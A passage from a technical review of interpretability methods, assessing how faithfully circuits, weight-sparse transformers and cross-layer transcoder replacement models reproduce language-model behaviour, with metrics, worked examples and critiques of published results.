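The first row shows that the circuit is faithful. The second shows that it is incomplete, because the network can do without A and the circuit can't. Wang and colleagues turned this into a criterion. A circuit is complete if, for every set K of its components,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In the example, choosing A as the set K gives |0 − 1| = 1, the worst possible score.

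GPT-2 small contains backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced only small differences. But when the researchers built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test they ran, and they could not explain most of the sets on which it failed.

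Their third criterion, minimality, requires every component to be necessary. For each component v there should be some set K for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is there because of backups. If the circuit in the example contains both A and B, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing A after B destroys the behaviour. Every head in the real circuit made a difference of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, which is not a high bar.

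Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the circuit that included more of the mechanism, and its weakness showed up only in the completeness tests.

### The same circuit can get very different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much the 87% depended on the way Wang and colleagues had measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, they scored the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure:

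- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score.
- Swapping in activations from another sentence, instead of averages, lowered it.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence, instead of sparing the positions where the circuit uses a head, also lowered it.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit presumably left out something that normally weakens this effect.

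The score even depends on whether you average across sentences before or after comparing the circuit with the model. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100% even though it is wrong about both sentences. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On the real circuit, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model poorly on many sentences despite a good average.

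Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the network output a name. Neither choice is wrong, but they require different circuits.

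This also changes how to read ACDC's poor scores on compiled networks. In the program that computes the fraction of x's, one connection matters only because it carries position numbers, which zeroing removes but swapping leaves intact. Conmy and colleagues had included this connection in the true circuit. Miller and colleagues instead defined the true circuit as the connections needed under swapping, and ACDC and two other methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. The low scores came from comparing ACDC's output with a circuit that didn't match the ablation, so they are not good evidence that the method fails on compiled networks.

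### Do published circuits pass statistical tests?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) wanted tests with a clear pass or fail. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, they proposed three:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of the rest of the network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
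- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

They applied these to two compiled networks and to four circuits that people had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
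| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("greater-than") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only two from GPT-2 small, and the others come from much smaller networks. Removing about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

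But the equivalence test is extremely strict, because it measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, not how much worse. A circuit that was always 1% worse would fail. The GPT-2 circuits did far better on an easier test, in which they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. They clearly pick out something important, even though they aren't the self-contained mechanisms that the word "circuit" suggests.

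Removing either GPT-2 circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs hurt performance more than removing the entire model in the same way. Mixing activations from two inputs can evidently do more damage than replacing them all. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore not a reliable sign that the circuit contains most of the mechanism.

### When faithfulness picks the worse circuit

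Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, which works only if the better circuit gets the higher score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They ran four circuit-finding methods on four language-model tasks, 30 times each, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method and task.

Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the intact model's on 100 prompts. The behavioural score was how often the circuit gave the intact model's answer, including its mistakes, on 100 other prompts. (For the greater-than task, it was how often the circuit gave a valid later year.) Geng and colleagues then counted the pairs in which faithfulness favoured the circuit with the worse behaviour:

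| Method | Pairs where faithfulness chose the worse circuit | Average behavioural loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

These percentages are less serious than they seem, because the losses are only one or two percentage points. That is very little on 100 prompts, so some of the reversals are probably noise. KL divergence and agreement on answers can also legitimately differ, since a small change in probabilities may change the top answer. Geng and colleagues had to ablate the rest of the network for both scores, so the behavioural score does not come from the circuit working inside the intact model. In these comparisons, they swapped in activations from other prompts for both scores.

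The choice of ablation can make the problem much worse. A separate experiment compared rival circuits made by exchanging some components of a published circuit for others. On the greater-than task, the worse rival scored as more faithful in 4.4% of pairs when activations were swapped, but in 53.4% when they were set to zero. The average loss in those zero-ablation cases was about 26 points.

Their explanation is that ablation removes the rest of the network and also changes the circuit's inputs. Suppose a name-mover head relies on a signal from outside the circuit about where the repeated name is. In the intact model, this signal comes from the same sentence, but during the test it comes from a different one, so the head may attend to the wrong name. A rival circuit that doesn't use the signal could then score higher, even if the intact model relies mainly on the circuit with the name-mover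 head.

To check this, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets. This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original mistakes, because a similar search with up to 50 attempts might also turn correct rankings into wrong ones.

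### Where circuit-finding methods stand

*MIB* gives researchers a common set of tasks, models and ablations, so their scores are at least comparable. Its circuit tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For the rest of the network, *MIB* uses activations from a matched input, usually one with a different answer. It defines faithfulness as

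f = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where ∅ is the model with everything ablated and F compares the logits of the two inputs' correct answers. An f of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the model's.

The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and summarises the results with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over all sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits all have an f of 1.5, its CPR is 1.5 and its CMD is 0.5. If they all match the model exactly, its CPR is only 1, but its CMD is 0, the best possible score. CPR is useful for finding the parts that help with a task. CMD is the right measure for a rebuild test because it penalises a copy for doing better than the original as well as for doing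 worse.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of a public competition on the benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The best CMD for each task, including the benchmark's own baselines, was:

| Task | Models | Random circuits | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 4 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 3 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.04–0.09 |
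| Easier science questions | 2 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.03–0.11 |
| Harder science questions | 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

By this measure, the simpler tasks are close to solved. Yet on the one network whose true circuit is known, the best AUC for telling true connections from false ones was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. One of the strongest methods on indirect object identification scored only 0.71 on that network. The comparison is loose because the networks are different, but it suggests that a method can match a model's behaviour without finding quite the right connections.

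Work from 2026 has not changed this picture much. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to existing gradient-based methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares two newer methods on twelve combinations of model and task, using circuits made of whole heads and layers. Based on the reported totals, the average CMD was 0.24 for one method and 0.92 for the other. The second method still had the better CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model.

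A CMD near zero means the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's preference between two answers on the tested prompts and with this ablation. It does not show that anyone understands what the circuit computes. The methods list connections but don't describe what information passes along them, so nobody could rebuild the behaviour from the list alone.

Wang and colleagues described what the attention heads in their circuit compute, and they tested this description separately by predicting a mistake. If GPT-2 small discards whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they instead added another mention of John, the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this input without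 knowing the circuit, but it tests the proposed mechanism in a way that faithfulness scores do not.

### Training networks to have readable circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to explain by training transformers in which most weights are zero. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections to trace.

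The researchers then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a training process searched for the smallest set of neurons and other small units that still reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, with everything else fixed at its average activation. The search guarantees that each circuit is sufficient, because it accepts only circuits that reach the target loss. To test whether the circuits were also necessary, the researchers ablated only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

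At the same target loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. One neuron in an early layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

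Understanding a circuit at this level lets researchers predict how the model will behave. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

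But they explained only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. They also acknowledge that the circuits don't fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests, replacing the supposedly irrelevant parts with activations from random inputs hurt a circuit's performance much more than replacing them with averages.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger improves both. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. As a possible way round these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one,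 with simple maps translating between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on short stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found serious problems with those circuits. Drori ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". If the search can build a circuit for a behaviour the model was never trained to have, the circuit it builds for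 a real behaviour may also work differently from the model's own mechanism.

Drori found signs of this in the real tasks. In one circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. The circuit worked only because its remaining units barely activated on anything except names. Some units also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

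The clearest case was a simplified version of indirect object identification, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked just as well. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the right answer almost no probability when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it 81% on average. These circuits had passed the sufficiency test by using a rule that the model evidently doesn't rely on.

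Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, so the results don't show that the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. The results are also evidence against the search for circuits, not against training with sparse weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, found that people can interpret a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

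## How closely do replacement models reproduce the original?

The circuits in the previous section ran on the network's own weights. To build a replacement model, researchers instead replace all the feedforward layers with trained transcoders. They hope that a transcoder's features are easier to interpret than the original neurons. If the replacement behaved like the original, people could study it instead. The best-known replacement models come from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes building them for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers.

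### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single feedforward layer. But language models often strengthen the same information over several layers, so ordinary transcoders need nearly the same feature in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this duplication by letting each feature contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

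a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

E_ℓ is a trained matrix with one row per feature, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder predicts the output of feedforward layer ℓ by adding up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Each D is another trained matrix. D_2→5, for instance, determines what the features in layer 2 add to the output of layer 5.

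Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first compares the predictions with the true outputs, y_ℓ:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², summed over all layers

The second penalises features for being active:

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c × ‖D_i‖ × a_i), summed over all features in all layers

Here ‖D_i‖ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's output vectors, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss however active it is. The loss is therefore roughly λ times the number of active features.

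The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its average reconstruction error was 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its average error was 21.7%.

### Running the replacement on its own

The full replacement model runs from start to finish without the original feedforward layers. It keeps the original attention heads, which compute their attention weights as usual. Each transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, but here its input contains the errors of earlier layers, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

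Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the full replacement and the original 18-layer model ranked the same token first. With their largest transcoder, this happened on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but gave it a probability below 80%, to leave out trivial predictions.

This makes the test harder than it sounds, because the predictions that are easiest to reproduce are missing. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The test also includes only prompts the original model got right, sometimes perhaps by a narrow margin, so even an equally good model trained separately would probably disagree with it on some. Still, a model that disagrees with the original on half of the nontrivial predictions isn't a close copy.

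Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features did worse, as did a simpler baseline that kept the original neurons but set weak activations to zero.

Figures for open models are hard to compare with the 50% because the prompts differ. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features for GPT-2 small. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy, with 79 features active on average. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 50 prompts for each stage of the memory tasks it studies. But if the next token in those tasks is usually obvious, even a poor replacement model would predict it.

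Performance also depends on how many layers the transcoders replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model's performance stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

### Matching one prompt exactly

To study how a model responds to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the rescaling factors from layer normalisation, and the error in each transcoder's prediction. In the local model, they fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values and add the errors back in as constants.

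The local model's output matches the original's exactly because the corrections guarantee it, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. If the true value is 10, a transcoder that predicts 7 gets a correction of 3, and one that predicts −50 gets a correction of 60, so the result is 10 either way. A transcoder with random weights would match just as well. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may use different mechanisms despite the match. The match also holds only for the prompt used to compute the corrections, since a different prompt needs new ones.

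Because the local model holds these quantities fixed, the effects of features on one another are simple to add up, and researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of each connection is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the strengths of the connections into a feature add up to its total input.

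For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model outputs "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the right letter in the right position, and these promote "DAG". The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers usually remove the less influential ones and group similar features by hand.

### Scoring an attribution graph

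Since the output always matches, researchers score an attribution graph by how much it depends on the errors. They ignore the signs of the connections and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. Suppose you start at the output and repeatedly step back to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with a probability equal to its share. You eventually reach either a prompt token or an error, because neither has any inputs.

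- The **replacement score** is the probability of ending at a token.
- The **attribution graph's completeness score** is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from an error, with more influential nodes counting for more.

Suppose every path has three steps and errors supply 20% of the input at each step. The attribution graph's completeness score is then 0.8, but its replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, because one error anywhere on a path counts against the whole path.

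Ameisen and colleagues give the scores for one example, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone":

| Transcoders, 10 million features in total | Attribution graph's completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary, one per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer transcoder has a much better replacement score even though errors supply almost the same share of the input at each step. Its shorter paths are a likely reason. On another prompt, paths from the tokens to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. If those lengths also applied here, the simple calculation above would give 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the real scores. This rough check suggests that most of the advantage in this example comes from taking fewer steps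 rather than making smaller errors.

The replacement score also tends to rise with the number of active features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four cross-layer transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features per token. More active features create more paths that avoid the errors, but they also give a person more to interpret.

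### Are transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they are accurate only if the original network also takes so few steps. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where it may not. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produce a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merges into features in the first layer. If the layers are only amplifying the same signal, merging them is a helpful simplification. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, and the cross-layer graph does not show this.

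The sparsity loss may encourage such shortcuts. Suppose a feature has one output vector of length 1, and c × a_i is 1. Its penalty is λ × tanh(1), or 0.76λ. Giving it a second output vector of length 1, for a later layer, raises the combined length only to √2 and the penalty to 0.89λ. Activating a separate feature in the later layer would add another 0.76λ. Training therefore favours a transcoder that predicts the later layer's output directly from the earlier feature, even if the original network computes it in two steps.

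Researchers demonstrated this on a toy network whose weights they had set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron,

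i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes. The feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, for example, directly sets e, h and i to 1. The transcoder therefore computes i directly from the inputs, whereas the real network computes i from e, f, g and h, and cutting that connection breaks the computation.

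A critic asked whether this matters, since a single layer can compute the function. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network gets its answer, and the original uses two steps. Another critic suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, because an unfaithful explanation matters mainly when it leads to wrong predictions about new cases. For example, if a = 3, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the original network outputs 2, even though c and d are the same. A transcoder that has only learned to recognise particular combinations of 1 and −1 would not necessarily produce the same output.

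It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows the true steps. In a cross-layer transcoder that the same researchers trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the influence on the output to features in the first two layers, while ordinary transcoders spread it fairly evenly. Different groups trained the two kinds of Gemma transcoder, so differences in training may have contributed.

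These results fit the argument, but they would also appear if the models really did spread single computations over several layers, which cross-layer transcoders are meant to simplify. One proposed fix is to penalise the length of each output vector separately, which raises the penalty for extra outputs. In one test on Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

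### Does the replacement react like the original?

If two models use the same mechanism, they should respond the same way when someone interferes with it. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness and tested it in several ways.

They first checked individual connections by ablating each feature in the original model on 20 prompts and measuring how much the activity of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the attribution graph had predicted, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. Some of this agreement is automatic, because they held the attention weights fixed in these experiments and the direct effect of one feature on another then follows almost entirely from the transcoder's weights. The test is therefore informative mainly about whether the graph also predicts indirect effects.

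They then compared the whole local replacement model with the original by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the effects could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders reproduce the original's outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, so matching the outputs more closely did not make the mechanism more faithful.

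Tests of particular explanations were more encouraging. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the first path but left the others mostly intact, and the model's answer changed from 95 to 98, which keeps the first digit and takes the last from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The separate paths seem to be real, but the graph doesn't fully predict the effects of interfering with them.

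Ameisen and colleagues describe the validation in their case studies as very coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features together, tried several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. They also often had to push features far beyond their normal values to change the output.

### Are the features really the network's own?

Goodfire compared its transcoder with an earlier analysis of the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year. In that analysis, individual neurons promoted years after the start year and suppressed years before it. Some of the transcoder's most influential features instead promoted high numbers regardless of the start year, and one was active only for start years between 06 and 14. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

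In a joint report from several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the narrow features probably result from training for sparsity. They note that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a kind of helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show separate features for different combinations of digits. Both accounts may predict the same answers, so comparing their outputs cannot show which is closer to the original computation.

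*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 transcoders for open models and found that many of their features were close copies of single neurons in the original layer. These "neuron features" made up a minority of each transcoder's features but around half of its activity in late layers.

For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how each output of the layer and of its transcoder would respond to a tiny change in each input. The similarity between these patterns was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of this agreement came from the transcoder's neuron features, which also scored about 0.3 on their own. All the other features together scored only 0.05.

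Retraining gave a similar result. When two transcoders differed only in their random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were usually neuron features. In a transcoder with about a million features, only around 22,000 reappeared in the second version. That is only slightly more than the number of neurons in the original layer, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activity count separately, even though the transcoder is about 50 times that size.

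The other features may still be useful for describing what a model represents. For two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that was active on the right phrase about 76% of the time, and almost never found such a neuron. But they are unsure how much the original model uses these features. They mainly studied ordinary transcoders, but in two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble neurons least. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

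### Replacing attention too

All these replacement models keep the original attention heads, and attribution graphs treat the attention weights as given. For some prompts this leaves out the most important step. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Earlier research on induction heads had already explained this kind of lookup, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph is a step backwards in this respect. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions, where the model copies the letter of the right answer but the graph doesn't show how it identified that answer.

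Anthropic's researchers had also tried to replace attention. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes training a layer with many simple heads to imitate an original attention layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, including ones that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy and the team couldn't overcome the difficulties in training the layer. They then developed multitoken transcoders, in which each feature moves information between positions using a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention weights. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which suggests that the model spreads its attention mechanisms over several heads. Because multitoken transcoders reuse the original attention weights, they can't explain those weights either.

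Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead explain the original attention heads without replacing them. Before a head converts its scores into weights, the score between two positions is a product of the residual streams at those positions, with a fixed matrix in between. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

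score = (u_1 + u_2 + …)ᵀ W (v_1 + v_2 + …) = Σ u_iᵀ W v_j

Here the u's are the features at the position that reads, the v's are the features at the position it might read from, and W is the head's matrix. The sums also include errors, so if each position has two features and an error, the score has nine terms, five of which involve an error.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the main terms suggested that the relevant heads attended partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical names for aunts. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it is not a rebuild, because the original heads are still part of the computation. Kamath and colleagues kept them partly because replacing the attention layers had let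 errors accumulate until they dominated the graphs.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a replacement attention layer with far more heads than the original, only a few of which are active on each token. Each head moves just one kind of information. Many of Lorsa's parameters were "dead", meaning that they never contributed anything. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction by starting training from the directions that the original attention heads use.

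In February 2026, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and the feedforward layers, and called the result a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate attribution graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs include which pairs of features led a head to attend to a particular position, the step missing from the "Aunt Sally" example. But Neuronpedia does not report how often the complete replacement predicts the same token as Qwen when it runs without error corrections, which a rebuild test would need to measure.

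### How bad is a small rise in loss?

A rise in loss is easier to judge when converted into training compute. Researchers fit a curve to the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, then use it to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the rebuilt model's loss.

As an invented example, suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 and the curve for its family is

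loss = 2.0 × (share of the original's compute)^(−0.05)

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 and loss scales with training compute C as C^−0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have a loss of 2.0 × 10^0.05 = 2.24. A rebuilt model with a loss of 2.24 therefore performs only as well as a model trained with 90% less compute. Yet if zero ablation gives a loss of 15, the rebuilt model recovers (15 − 2.24) / (15 − 2.0), or about 98% of the loss.

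In 2024, Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but the resulting model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They replaced activations at only one point in the network and ran the rest of GPT-4 as usual, whereas a full replacement model has errors in every layer.

The conversion is limited because it requires a reliable curve for similar models and because two models with the same loss can have different strengths. An average rise in loss of 0.24 could mean that every prediction is slightly worse, or that a tenth of the predictions are worse by 2.4 and the rest are unchanged. A smaller model with the same loss might fail on quite different predictions.

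Ameisen and colleagues report top-token agreement instead of loss, so their 50% can't be converted in this way. Lindsey and colleagues report the KL divergence between GPT-2 and a full replacement built from ordinary transcoders with an added shortcut. It was 0.33, and fell to 0.20 after they trained the transcoders further to match GPT-2's outputs. If GPT-2's probabilities exactly matched how often each token comes next, the KL divergence would equal the rise in loss. By that rough standard, even 0.20 is about as large as the gap in the example, so it may well represent a substantial loss of ability.

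### What is in the remaining error?

Larger transcoders reduce the reconstruction error, and Ameisen and colleagues think some of the remaining error comes from concepts for which the transcoder has no feature. But the size of the error doesn't reliably predict how much it changes the model's output. When Lindsey and colleagues trained their transcoders to match GPT-2's outputs, the KL divergence fell by about 40%, while the unexplained share of the variance stayed at about 23%. Errors of the same size can evidently change the output much less if they point in directions that have little effect on later layers.

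The replacement score didn't improve either, falling from 0.723 to 0.705 even though the model's outputs had become more accurate. An attribution graph with a better score therefore doesn't necessarily come from a replacement that behaves more like the original.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found an even larger gap between reconstruction and behaviour. They kept only the most active neurons in each feedforward layer of Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero. This alone worked badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found for their models. But when they passed each layer's output through an additional trained matrix, the KL divergence dropped below that of the transcoders they tested, even though the reconstruction error remained much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

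Part of this advantage may come from training the additional matrix partly to reduce KL divergence. Transcoders can benefit from similar training, as the GPT-2 result shows, so a fairer comparison would train both this way. Even so, because such a simple baseline performs well, a low KL divergence is weaker evidence for a transcoder's features.

The errors are also unevenly distributed. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suspect this happened because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. An average score over typical prompts can therefore hide failures on unusual ones, including many attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

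People can also misunderstand the features a transcoder does contain. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake only because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. The wrong label would not have changed the reconstruction error, top-token agreement or replacement score, because a replacement model runs on its weights and never uses the descriptions people give its features.

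## What happens when sentences or code replace parts of a language model?

To test descriptions of a network's features, researchers have to make the network depend on those descriptions. When they did this with one-sentence descriptions of the features in one layer, the network performed about as well as it did with the layer deleted. Python programs have worked better as replacements for attention heads, but the easiest heads to replace were often ones the model barely needs.

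### Scoring a description by simulation

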